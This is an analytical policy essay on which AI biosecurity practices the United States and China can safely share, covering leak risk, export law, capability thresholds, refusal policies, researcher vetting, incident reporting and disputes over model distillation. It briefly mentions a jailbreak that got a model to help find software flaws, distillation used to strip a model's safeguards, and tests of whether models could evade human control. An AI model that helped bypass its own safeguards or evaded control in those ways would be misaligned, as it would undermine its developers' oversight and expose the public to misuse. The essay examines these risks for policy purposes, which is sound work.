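- *Loss of a trade secret.* An American DNA supplier shows a Chinese competitor its software for checking orders quickly and cheaply. The competitor copies the software and wins some of the supplier's customers. The American company loses money, but the world may be slightly safer.
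- *Loss of military advantage.* American officials tell Chinese officials which pathogens their detection systems would miss. If the two countries later fought, China would know where American defences were weak.
- *Information hazard.* American and Chinese scientists exchange a detailed set of questions and answers that they use to test AI models for dangerous biological knowledge. A terrorist group obtains a copy and learns from the answers. Both countries are worse off, even if both governments acted in good faith.

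Trusting the rival solves much of the problem with trade secrets and military advantage, but much less of the problem with information hazards. China would have strong reasons to keep the test questions from terrorists, but, like the United States, it could still lose them through a careless employee, a hacked server or an insider with a grudge. Each additional holder adds another possible source of leaks. An American official deciding whether to share such an item should therefore consider both China's intentions and how securely the Chinese laboratory stores its files.

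The damage is also harder to repair than when a company loses a trade secret or a military reveals a weakness. The company can sue or develop something better, and the military can sometimes fix the weakness, but no one can take knowledge back from a terrorist group.

### Would better safeguards make a rival more dangerous?

Sharing safety methods can also encourage a rival to take more risks. In *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), the American research organisation RAND compares safety technology to seatbelts and brakes, which could help Chinese organisations "drive faster and more dangerously". If Chinese developers could make AI more reliable, China would be more likely to use it in important civilian and military systems. That could make China a stronger competitor. It could also put safer but still unreliable AI into weapons systems, or lead to accidents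 that spread beyond China's borders.

RAND adds that safety work can improve AI directly in three ways. Some methods can serve different purposes from the start. For example, a developer can use human feedback to train a model to respect freedom or to follow Communist Party ideology. Other methods are easy to repurpose. A test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks can become material for training a model to carry them out. Finally, research into how models work internally has inspired a few designs that are more efficient, which are especially useful to Chinese developers who can't buy the best chips.

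One reply is that China's researchers are good enough to discover most of these methods themselves. RAND accepts that this is partly true, but thinks a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if AI progress speeds up. It concludes that the United States would be safer avoiding technical cooperation and instead discussing risk-management procedures, definitions of unacceptable danger and accident reporting. The United States might also learn from China's experience. All three Chinese AI regulations in force when RAND wrote required some form of incident reporting, so Chinese officials had practical experience with a policy that Americans were still discussing. RAND concedes that even non-technical advice could have some of the seatbelt effect.

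In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) is more willing to share technical methods. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that if a method made models 25% safer and 2% more capable, Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt it. He thinks the two countries' approaches to testing for dangerous abilities, such as discovering new pathogens, are among the most valuable things they could exchange. He admits that in some areas there is "a fine line" between testing for an ability and learning how to build it. If the technical details prove too risky to share, he would have experts discuss their general approach to testing instead.

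The principle is sound, but Sheehan's figures only illustrate it, because nobody can measure safety and capability in percentages like these. The 2% could also matter a good deal if it concerned something with military value. Still, the principle is better than a general rule against technical subjects, because a technical method can be harmless and a non-technical conversation about which threats a government fears most can be dangerous.

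The seatbelt objection is also weaker for biosecurity than for AI safety in general. A filter that blocks questions about pathogens doesn't make a model better at flying a drone, and better checks on DNA orders don't improve a model at all. The objection applies mainly to developers that would hold back a powerful model until it had good safeguards. Some might, but Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 despite its weak record on weapons questions. If a company would release its models anyway, better safeguards are mostly an improvement. The objection is stronger against sharing methods that make AI more reliable in general, because militaries want reliability too.

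### A test for a single item

Someone deciding whether to share a particular document, tool or piece of data can ask:

1. What would the other side do differently if it had the item, and how much would that reduce the risk of an outbreak?
2. Would the item make AI models more capable, and whose models would benefit most?
3. Would it reveal a company's trade secrets or a gap in a country's defences?
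4. Would the exchange give the rival access to models, computers or laboratories that it could misuse?
5. What could a terrorist do with the item if it leaked?
6. How much of it is already public?

A practice is worth sharing if the reduction in risk outweighs the losses from sharing it. If the practice is already public, those losses are smaller because rivals and terrorists can already read about it, though a government can still do harm by pointing to the most dangerous parts. The benefit is also smaller, since the rival may already be using it.

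This calculation uses invented numbers to show how the answers fit together. Suppose an outbreak would cause 1,000 units of harm and has a 0.10% chance of happening in a given year. The expected harm is then 1 unit a year. If sharing an item lowers the chance to 0.08%, the expected harm falls to 0.8 units a year, a gain of 0.2.

Two items could each bring this gain but carry different risks. One is a written threshold, which states how capable a model must be before its developer adds safeguards or delays its release. The other is an elicitation method for biological tests. Sharing either one does 0.05 units of harm to the United States by reducing its lead. The threshold would be harmless no matter who had it. The elicitation method has a 10% chance of leaking, and a leak would raise the yearly chance of an outbreak by 0.5 percentage points. That increase would cause 5 units of expected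 harm, so the 10% chance of a leak adds 0.5 units.

| | Written threshold | Elicitation method |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from a lower risk of outbreak | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| Lost lead | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Expected harm from a leak | 0 | −0.50 |
| Net result | +0.15 | −0.35 |

The United States should share the threshold and keep the elicitation method private. Making the method more useful would probably not change this, because sharing it would break even only at a gain of 0.55, which means removing more than half of the yearly risk. Better security could help more, since sharing the method would become worthwhile if the chance of a leak fell below 3%.

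The result for the threshold is also less certain than it looks, because the gain of 0.2 assumes that Chinese developers would act on the threshold. If the chance of that were only one in four, the expected gain would fall to 0.05, which barely offsets the loss from sharing it.

Nobody can measure most of these inputs. Deliberate outbreaks are too rare to give a reliable yearly rate, and nobody has observed how that rate changes when a rival adopts a safeguard. Researchers can't say precisely how much AI helps an attacker, because the laboratory trial with novices was consistent with a wide range of effects. The chance of a leak depends on the security of organisations that don't reveal their weaknesses, and the harm from a leak depends on who finds the information.

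The American lead is somewhat easier to estimate. According to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, CAISI judged in July 2026 that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 was comparable overall to an American model released about six months earlier. But nobody knows how to weigh a month of lead against a small change in the chance of a pandemic, and American and Chinese officials would surely weigh them differently.

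The calculation is therefore more useful for comparing items than for valuing any one of them. If two items bring the same benefit and give up the same amount of lead, the one that would be harmless after a leak is the better one to share under any plausible numbers. But whether the elicitation method is worth sharing at all depends almost entirely on a guess about leaks. A cautious government would count that against the method, because it can stop sharing later but can't recall leaked information.

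### What US export law allows

Even a practice that passes this test may need a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs export controls that cover "technology" as well as goods. The law firm Mayer Brown, in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, explains "technology" as information required to develop, produce or use an item. Under BIS's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the rules, information that doesn't meet this definition is generally not covered. The rules probably don't cover a policy on staff checks or a written threshold for delaying a model, but they would cover instructions for producing a pathogen on the control list.

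The rules also exclude technology that is already "published". *§ 734.7 Published*, in the online federal regulations (eCFR), defines this as unclassified technology or software that the public can obtain and freely pass on, such as material in an open library, at a public conference or on a public website. A manuscript that a scientist sends to a foreign co-author or a journal editor also counts, provided the scientist intends to make it public if the journal accepts it.

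The exceptions cover certain encryption software and computer files that machines can use directly to make guns, but not dangerous biology. An unclassified method therefore counts as published once its author posts it online, even if it is hazardous, so scientists can't assume that a published method is safe. Separate provisions still restrict what Americans may do to support anyone's biological weapons programme.

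Another exemption covers fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and for which they have accepted no commercial or national-security restrictions. If researchers decide to keep part of their results restricted, the exemption no longer covers that part. A biologist who responsibly withholds a dangerous detail from publication may therefore need a licence to show it to a vetted Chinese colleague, even though publishing everything would require no licence under these rules.

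If an American researcher explains controlled technology to a Chinese colleague in Boston, BIS treats the conversation as a "deemed export" to the colleague's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. A deemed export can also occur when a visitor sees equipment that reveals how the technology works, and Boston College's *Key Definitions* lists demonstrations, oral briefings and site visits among the ways it can happen. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports*, universities and biochemical firms are typical users of deemed-export licences, and US permanent residents are exempt from the rule. A laboratory tour for Chinese safety officers could therefore require legal advice, even if they receive no documents.

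Not everything covered by the rules needs a licence. That depends on the technology, the destination and the recipient. But biology gets particular attention. The control list includes pathogens, toxins and related technology, mostly in line with the Australia Group, whose 43 members coordinate controls on chemical and biological items, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2023). Separate arms regulations cover agents developed or modified to cause more harm, according to *Controlled Items*, guidance from Oregon Health & Science University.

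The rules are looser for people who write standards. Companies may release some technology to foreign participants while developing a standard that they intend to publish. This exemption mainly covers technology that is not on the control list, or is listed only for anti-terrorism reasons. An American DNA supplier could probably use it to work with a Chinese competitor on a common way of checking customers. It would be much less useful for discussing how listed pathogens work.

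The law is least settled for AI models themselves. In January 2025 BIS introduced a control on the weights of the most advanced closed models. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* notes that the control exempted models whose weights were already public. The government later said it would not enforce the rule, and a new rule, effective 19 November 2026, formally rescinds it, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

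But companies still aren't free to give foreigners access, even though that control has ended. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, including the company's own foreign employees, could use its Mythos and Fable models. Press reports linked the letter to fears about cyberattacks. Anthropic said it couldn't block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. A second letter on 26 June exempted selected partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Access to Fable returned on 1 July with additional safeguards. The government never published the order in the *Federal Register*, its official journal, according to National Law Review.

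Mayer Brown calls the letter's approach novel because it treats using a model over the internet as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had said that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. One of Anthropic's customers has challenged the letter in court. Until the courts or Congress settle the question, an American company can't tell from the written rules whether it may let a Chinese expert test its model remotely. It can ask BIS for an advisory opinion before agreeing to the test.

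## AI safety practices that carry little risk to share

Six AI safety practices carry little risk to share because they consist mostly of rules rather than techniques for testing or improving models. They are written capability thresholds, broad policies on which biological requests to refuse, procedures for vetting researchers, the general design of an evaluation programme, incident reporting forms and the organisation of a testing institute. Any of them can become sensitive if discussed in enough detail.

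In *Topics for track IIs*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, Guest and Williams (2024) looked for subjects that American and Chinese experts could discuss without causing either of two kinds of leak. "Proliferation" means spreading knowledge of how to build AI systems with greater offensive or dual-use abilities. "Unintended capabilities disclosure" means revealing, against a government's wishes, how capable a country's systems already are. They consider a subject low-risk if experts can discuss it without sharing non-public technical details or non-public facts about anyone's capabilities. Their list includes lessons from tests and audits, companies' safety policies, national regulation, "red lines", and norms for publishing research.

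Discussing even these practices can indirectly reveal sensitive information. If an American expert mentions that a company has started testing for a particular danger, Chinese participants may infer that its models could now pose that danger. Guest and Williams give the example of participants who keep stressing AI-designed biological weapons, which may lead others to conclude, rightly or wrongly, that AI has become better at designing them. The risk is smaller for companies that already publish their test results with each model.

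Guest and Williams also separate tests of offensive capabilities, such as knowledge of biological weapons, from tests of whether a model could evade human control. They would share technical details only about tests of evasion, because a rival could acquire an offensive capability by using the techniques that testers use to elicit it from a model. Methods for testing biological capabilities are therefore riskier to share. Guest and Williams allow an exception if a rival seems likely to cause an accident and unlikely to use the capability on purpose, but American officials who suspect China of keeping a biological weapons programme would hardly accept that the exception applies.

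### Capability thresholds

Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and many promised stronger precautions if a model crosses a set threshold, according to ZDNet Korea's *"인류 통제 벗어날 수도"…세계 석학들이 보낸 적색 경보*, a summary of this year's *International AI Safety Report*.

The leading American companies define biological danger in similar terms. Anthropic's lower threshold covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, and its higher threshold covers novel weapons. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* makes nearly the same distinction. It rates a model "High" if it could help a novice create a known threat, and "Critical" if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one or could itself carry out the whole process without human help. The September 2025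 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has a single threshold for models that could help people with low or medium resources cause severe harm.

China has two main counterparts. The first is the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published in July 2025. It covers biological threats and sets yellow lines, which serve as early warnings, and red lines, which mark intolerable outcomes. The second is the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, wrote under the guidance of China's internet regulator. It covers AI risks of every kind, from supply chains to robots.

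| Framework | Biological danger | What the developer should do | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Help for people with basic training to make known weapons; help with novel weapons | Strengthen safeguards and security | Company policy |
| OpenAI | Help for novices with known threats; help for experts with new ones | Add safeguards before release, and for the higher threshold during development too | Company policy |
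| Google DeepMind | Help for people with low or medium resources to cause severe harm | Reduce the risk before release | Company policy |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Yellow and red lines for biological threats | At yellow, limit deployment and add safeguards; at red, suspend development or deployment | Voluntary |
| TC260 | One grading scheme for AI risks of all kinds | Match precautions to the grade | Guidance |

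The two sides agree that precautions should grow with the danger, and that a model's ability to help with biological weapons justifies strong ones. They also deal with uncertainty in similar ways. When Shanghai AI Laboratory tested leading models in 2025, it couldn't rule out that most of them had crossed its yellow line for biological and chemical risks. American companies had reached similarly inconclusive results that year and added precautions anyway.

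It is less clear how much biological risks matter to the Chinese government. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) considered it significant that the previous version of TC260's framework included chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. But the preface to version 3.0 focuses on AI agents, automated cyberattacks and models that improve themselves. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, the government warned about AI and dual-use chemicals in its white paper on arms control but did not mention AI and biological weapons there. Chinese scientists have been more explicit. In April 2026 Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, two of China's best-known computer scientists, met Western colleagues in London, and the group's statement called the spread of biological misuse a shared threat (Tsinghua AIR, *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害*, 2026).

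No government sets these thresholds by law. A California law in force since January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but each company chooses its own thresholds and can change them. TC260's framework isn't mandatory, though the legal scholar Wen Yuheng says in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that regulators may use it as a benchmark.

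China's binding duties are in its rules on generative AI services. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that these rules can require a security assessment and a filing before launch, and that regulators may inspect training data and algorithms. But the rules apply to companies that offer a service to the public, and publishing a model's weights may not clearly count as doing so. The binding rules are therefore weakest for open-weight models, where better thresholds would help most.

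A shared threshold could help close this gap. TC260 has issued three versions of its framework in three years, so it could fairly quickly add a biological threshold for releasing weights, giving regulators a standard for judging developers. American companies would lose almost nothing by explaining how they set their own thresholds. The sensitive part is the evidence behind a threshold, such as the questions a model had to answer correctly before its developer decided it had crossed the threshold.

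Sharing can build on some existing agreement. Johns Hopkins University's Center for Health Security and Tianjin University's biosafety centre both endorsed the INHR recommendations, which include that governments develop standards for testing before release and for company programmes built around capability thresholds.

### Policies on which biological requests to refuse

A refusal policy lists the kinds of requests an AI model should decline. Under a broad policy, a model might refuse to help make a pathogen more dangerous, help with textbook biology and vaccine research, and send doubtful cases to human reviewers. American companies already publish usage rules that forbid work on biological weapons, but they say much less about doubtful cases.

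A Chinese developer could use such a policy to write instructions for the people who train its models. The policy might have improved Kimi K2.5's weak record on weapons questions if Moonshot lacked knowledge, but it would have been less likely to help if the company had other priorities. Sharing it would carry so little risk that it might be worth doing just to see whether it helps.

A terrorist would learn little from a policy written at this level, since anyone can ask a chatbot a question and see whether it refuses. A long list of borderline cases would be more dangerous because it would show which details experts consider important. The policy should therefore describe purposes and broad types of work, and leave out particular organisms and methods.

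The policy also needs to protect legitimate research, or scientists will go to other models, as some did according to Anthropic's threat report. American developers might study China's rule on this. Under security requirements that TC260 published in 2024, a provider keeps at least 500 questions that its model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. In tests, the model must refuse at least 95% of the forbidden questions and no more than 5% of the permitted ones. The forbidden questions mainly concern political content and discrimination, but the same test would work for biology. It would show whether a developer had achieved a high refusal rate merely by blocking anything that mentions a virus.

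Guest and Williams note that tools for blocking harmful requests don't usually make a model more useful, which counts in favour of sharing them. But the Chinese government requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", and a tool that blocks questions about pathogens might also block questions about protests. Americans can avoid most of this problem by sharing the biological policy but not the software that enforces it.

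### Vetting researchers who need fuller access

Some biologists need help that a model with strict safeguards refuses to give. A developer can check who they are, where they work, what they intend to do and who oversees their laboratory, then give them a version with fewer restrictions. The developer can also record how they use the model and withdraw access if something looks wrong.

Companies in both countries have given selected organisations access to AI models for computer security. Z.AI gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners before anyone else. Anthropic's Project Glasswing let selected organisations use its Mythos model to find flaws in their own software. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that the project grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, and that Anthropic's chief executive refused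 a Chinese think tank's request for access. MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep Chinese access to American models off the agenda because the idea is politically toxic in Washington.

People can explain how they decide who gets access without granting it. Guest and Williams's rule is to share a protective measure if knowing how it works doesn't make it easier to get around. They think experts could discuss good practice for controlled access without weakening it. For example, a requirement that applicants have an institutional sponsor and an approved research plan can be shared under this rule, because a terrorist who reads it still has to find a sponsor. The rule excludes the signs that reviewers use to spot a forged application, as well as any detailed account of how a company protects its model weights.

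A Chinese company that runs a biological model on its own servers could use the shared criteria to offer the riskiest functions only to vetted laboratories, instead of opening them to everyone or removing them. For open-weight models, vetting can limit access only during a trial period before release.

Scientists reached Claude through a platform and a reseller that Anthropic hadn't authorised. This suggests that AI developers in both countries need to know whom their customers serve, as well as who those customers are.

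Common vetting criteria, which each country applies to its own researchers, avoid the problems of a more ambitious scheme in which each country accepts the other's vetting. Under that scheme, a Chinese university could vouch for a scientist who wanted to use an American model, but the governments would have to exchange personal data and trust each other's judgement of who is safe, and American export law might still prevent access.

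### The design of an evaluation programme

The design of an evaluation programme specifies who tests a model, at what stages, and what they compare it with. It needn't include the test questions or the elicitation techniques, so it is far safer to share than a complete test.

An American and a Chinese laboratory could agree on every measurement of a model and still disagree about whether it is dangerous, if they compare it with different baselines. OpenAI's threshold for novices compares a model with the tools available in 2021. Concordia AI and Z.AI, in their framework for open-weight models, ask what a new model adds to the help that people can already get cheaply elsewhere. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of novices could complete a task with the tools of 2021, 9% with the chatbots now freely available and 10% with a new model. The new model doubles the 2021 success rate but adds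 only one percentage point to what today's chatbots allow. A fixed baseline makes every later model look risky, even one that adds nothing new, while a moving baseline can let the danger rise in steps that each seem too small to stop.

Experts could explain these choices to each other without exposing anything. Each side would learn how to read the other's results and might notice a flaw in its own method.

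The two countries also divide testing differently. In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies describes three layers: companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators do spot checks. He also wants testers to keep updating their tests as the technology changes. American companies test their own models and sometimes let outside bodies such as CAISI test them too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed going further by placing independent evaluators inside AI companies with continuing access to training. Zhao points out that Chinese rules give outside evaluators no such role.

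Li describes how the system is supposed to work, but another official quoted by CNR, Wang Zhiwei of a technical centre under the internet regulator, says that China still needs regular professional tests to find contaminated training data and hidden backdoors in open-source components. He says it also needs such tests to measure the strength of safeguards. Americans could learn from China's spot checks, which can catch companies that test carefully only when they expect an inspection. Chinese officials could learn from American experience with outside testers, including what access testers need to do the job properly.

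For biology, INHR also recommends that testers avoid laboratory work that could create something truly dangerous, and use safe substitutes where they need an experiment. It recommends assessing models together with the robots and software that users might connect to them. These rules make testing safer, so it would be hard to justify keeping them from a rival.

MacCarthy and Schonander go further and propose that the governments exchange testing protocols and methods for attacking models to find their weaknesses. A "testing protocol" can be anything from a one-page schedule to a detailed manual, so negotiators should settle which they mean before putting it on an agenda.

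### Incident definitions and reporting forms

An incident reporting system needs a definition of an incident, a reporting deadline, a form and someone to receive the reports. The blank form is safe to share even when a completed one would be highly sensitive. It might have fields for the date, the type of model, the kind of failure, its severity and whether the problem continues, but none for the dangerous content itself.

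China has more experience with fast compulsory reporting. According to Mondaq's *Data Newsletter*, rules that took effect in November 2025 require operators of critical infrastructure to report cybersecurity incidents within one hour, central government bodies within two and other network operators within four. Reports of the most serious incidents then go to national authorities. Companies can report through six channels, including a telephone hotline, a website and WeChat. They face heavier penalties if they hide an incident with serious consequences or falsify their report of it.

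California's deadlines are much longer. Its law gives large AI developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law deals specifically with AI, including catastrophic harm from help with biological weapons, whereas the Chinese deadlines apply to cybersecurity incidents generally. Those deadlines may not apply when a chatbot gives a user dangerous advice about a pathogen without any break-in or system failure. Neither system therefore offers a ready-made model for biology.

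The United States could still learn from how China organises reporting. Deadlines that depend on the type of operator and the seriousness of the incident seem sensible, as does having several easy ways to report. American officials could also ask what China has learned from experience, such as how many of the one-hour reports turn out to be wrong or useless, and whether companies report too much to protect themselves or call incidents minor to avoid attention. Chinese officials may not answer candidly, but even general answers would help an American agency design its own reporting form.

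The one-hour deadline would probably be a mistake for biology. A power company knows quickly that its network is down, but an AI company that notices suspicious questions about a virus may need days to work out whether the user is a terrorist or a vaccine researcher. Anthropic couldn't establish harmful intent in any of its five published cases, even after investigating them. A short initial notice followed by a fuller report would suit biology better.

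Rival American companies have shown that competitors can agree on what to report to each other. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that its member companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had signed an agreement to share information about threats, exploitable flaws in their models, and capabilities of concern. Each company has a commercial reason to hide its own failures, but it also benefits from hearing about the others' failures early, because a trick that defeats one company's safeguards often works on another's.

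The agreement's categories are a useful precedent, but it is a weak precedent for sharing the information in them with China. Its members are all American, operate under the same laws and can sue each other in the same courts. The public also can't tell how much information they have exchanged. Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance described a similar role for industry bodies in China, telling CNR that they can pass incidents, notices and other shareable knowledge on to users and security companies. The American and Chinese associations could compare their categories and blank forms without exchanging the actual reports. This would also make the incident notification mechanism that Washington has proposed easier to use if the two governments adopt it, because both sides would already mean the same thing by a "serious" incident.

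### How to organise a testing institute

Governments that want to test AI models themselves have to decide which ministry runs the institute, whether it can compel companies to cooperate, how it protects their secrets and how it recruits people who could earn more in industry. RAND includes lessons from setting up and running such an institute among the non-technical subjects that are less risky to discuss with China. Much of this information is already public in statutes, budgets and job advertisements. The parts to withhold are security arrangements and the contents of tests.

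The possible benefit is larger than it sounds, because China's equivalent works quite differently. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which began in February 2025, describes itself as China's counterpart to the British and American institutes. A separate Carnegie Endowment paper (2025) found that its main function at the time was to represent China internationally, while organisations such as Shanghai AI Laboratory did the testing. RAND does not consider this a great obstacle, since American experts can talk to the organisations that do the work.

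A Chinese official who wanted a national testing body could use American and British experience to argue for one and to avoid early mistakes. INHR recommends that governments build testing capacity, with testers from several fields who look for dangerous abilities and others who work out how to fix the weaknesses. Chinese officials might reasonably think they can manage without such a body, because TC260 already brings many institutions together and Chinese regulators have inspection powers that CAISI lacks. The United States could learn from those powers, especially how inspectors examine a company's training data without leaking its trade secrets.

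### Does sharing public documents add anything?

Most of what is safe to share is already public, so sharing it may seem pointless. The American companies publish their thresholds on their websites. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, has written a complete template for a company safety policy. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* is free for anyone to copy and is available in simplified Chinese, English and French. A Chinese developer that wants a biological threshold could quickly adopt one from these documents.

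This objection is largely right about the documents themselves. China's frameworks show that Chinese experts have already read the American ones, so sharing them again would accomplish nothing.

A published policy leaves out how people apply it. A threshold may refer to "meaningful" help for a "novice" without specifying whether a second-year biology student counts as one. The policy also won't show how often the company came close to the threshold, which staff objected or how much the precautions delayed the release. So Guest and Williams put lessons from implementation first among their recommended subjects. A company could discuss many of these lessons without naming a model, but some of the most useful ones would come from unreleased models, which it couldn't discuss safely.

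Conversation can also prompt new work. In February 2026, Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy met with the Brookings Institution in Munich to discuss AI misuse by non-state actors. A month later the center published *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (Lu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), an essay collection that grew partly out of those talks. It includes chapters on what China can do at home and on whether the two countries can contain the problem together. This is a small result, and the contributors might have written the essays anyway. But the collection has Chinese experts explain a shared danger to Chinese readers in their own language, which a translated American policy probably wouldn't do as well.

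Another reason to discuss simple subjects now, according to RAND, is that experts who know each other will find it easier to cooperate if a more urgent danger appears later. That benefit is real but hard to measure. It justifies some meetings and travel but not concessions, so the United States shouldn't, for example, relax its chip controls in return for a discussion of documents that anyone can download.

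### Can a country bend shared standards to its advantage?

Safety standards can also include political demands. According to the Korean commentary *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* in OhmyNews, TC260's framework lists supply-chain disruption caused by some countries' export controls among the inherent safety risks of AI. Its principles for trustworthy AI include respect for national sovereignty and the right not to be forced to choose sides. If American negotiators accepted the whole framework as a joint standard, Beijing could cite it to argue that US chip controls make AI less safe.

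Americans also combine safety with national advantage. Amodei pairs his proposal to slow the development of the most powerful models with measures to preserve the American lead, such as blocking chip sales to China. Zhao expects Beijing to judge such proposals by their effect on competition as well as on safety. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of Chinese organisations promoting favourable telecommunications standards, but the temptation to seek national advantage exists in both countries.

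To reduce it, MacCarthy and Schonander suggest the "parallel" approach that Sheehan recommends. Each country explains what it does about a particular risk and then decides for itself what to adopt, without making any promise that depends on the other's. American companies could take the idea of two-sided refusal tests from TC260 and ignore its views on export controls. There would be no joint text for either government to distort. Neither could hold the other to a commitment, but this matters less for practices that each country would benefit from adopting alone.

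Keeping the subject narrow also helps. A discussion of how to define an AI-related biological incident is less likely to turn into an argument about semiconductors than a discussion of a general statement on "AI safety."

Even a narrow and honest standard can affect the two countries unequally. MacCarthy and Schonander observe that almost all Chinese models are open, and that China would see pressure to restrict them as a hidden attempt to hold back its industry. A rule against publishing the weights of models above a biological threshold would therefore hurt Chinese companies more than most of their American rivals, who sell access to closed models. The United States also encourages open models, so the rule could hurt its developers too. Negotiators could make the rule easier to accept by tying it to a model's biological capabilities, applying it equally to both countries' models, and leaving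 the great majority of open models unrestricted.

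## Information that is risky to share, and safer forms of it

Thresholds, refusal policies and blank reporting forms are safe to share mainly because they omit the details behind them, such as the questions in a test or the record of a filter that failed. A foreign developer would often find those details more useful than the policy, but so might a competitor, an enemy or a terrorist. Sometimes a reduced form, such as a test score without the questions, keeps most of the benefit.

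| Item | Who loses from disclosure, and how | Safer form |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights and training methods | The company loses its product and the state loses its lead; everyone is at risk if users strip out the safeguards | Common standards for guarding weights |
| Questions and answers in dangerous-capability tests | Everyone, because attackers can learn from them | Scores without questions |
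| Elicitation methods | The company and the state, because rivals can improve their own models | An account of how hard the testers tried |
| Filter designs and records of failures | The company and everyone, because the records show how to get past the filter | The type and seriousness of a failure, after a repair |
| Lists of data removed from training | Everyone, because the list points to the most dangerous papers | Broad categories, or encrypted comparison |
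| Intelligence on named suspects | The state loses sources, and innocent people may suffer | A warning without its source |
| Classified assessments of biological threats | The state, because they reveal its sources and weak points | A general, unclassified judgement |
| Human genetic data | The people it describes, and in both governments' view the state | Totals that each country works out for itself |

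### Model weights and training methods

No biosecurity purpose requires sharing a model's weights. Anthropic could show a Chinese expert how Claude responds to questions about pathogens without giving up the model. Developers can also keep most training methods private and share only the advice that matters for safety, such as what kinds of data to leave out.

Each country still has an interest in how well the other protects its model weights, since a thief could steal a closed model from a Chinese company and use it against Americans. Bucknall and colleagues think that companies must keep their specific security measures confidential, but that countries could develop common standards for protecting weights. An outside inspector could then confirm that a company meets the standard without getting access to the weights. They cite nuclear safeguards inspections as a precedent.

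### The dispute over copied models

A competitor can copy much of what a model does by training another model on its answers, without breaking into the developer's computers. This is called distillation, and developers routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax distilled Claude through more than 16 million exchanges on about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages only about 670 exchanges per account, so many of the accounts may have looked like ordinary heavy users.

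The US government has since made similar accusations. *White House accuses China of copying American AI models in 'industrial-scale' campaign* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes an April memo in which Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that distillation also lets copiers deliberately remove a model's security measures. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that three American security agencies issued a joint advisory in September naming Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, as well as the three companies that Anthropic had accused. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

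China denies the charge. *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesperson who credited China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength". *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry called distillation a common, neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if the US government used the issue to suppress Chinese companies.

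The two governments disagree less about distillation than their language suggests. The American agencies also recognise it as legitimate in research, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*. They object to the use of unauthorised access to extract restricted abilities, which the ministry's defence of distillation doesn't address. Outsiders would need the companies' account records to settle the matter, but those records would also show the accused companies how Anthropic caught them, so the best evidence for the accusation is risky to share too.

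For biosecurity, the dispute matters most when foreigners test a model. A tester who puts thousands of biology questions to a model with its filters off ends up with answers that would be ideal for training a copy. According to Just Security, the US government is concerned that extracted abilities will reach Chinese military and intelligence systems. An American company could limit the risk by capping the number of questions, or by running the test itself and sending only the results.

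### The suspension of June 2026

Anthropic believed that a jailbreak, a way to bypass a model's safeguards, prompted the order that cut foreigners off from its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, rather than this copying. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of its security concern, but the company believed officials had heard of a jailbreak that got Fable to help find software flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and said that it had turned up only a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find.

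Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June. By then Anthropic had promised to address the models' security risks and to work with the government on standards for future models. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the restrictions the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

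If an American company promised Chinese experts regular access to its model, a similar order could end that access overnight. The company's own test results would be a more dependable basis for cooperation, since no foreigner would have to use the model.

### Why evaluations are the hard case

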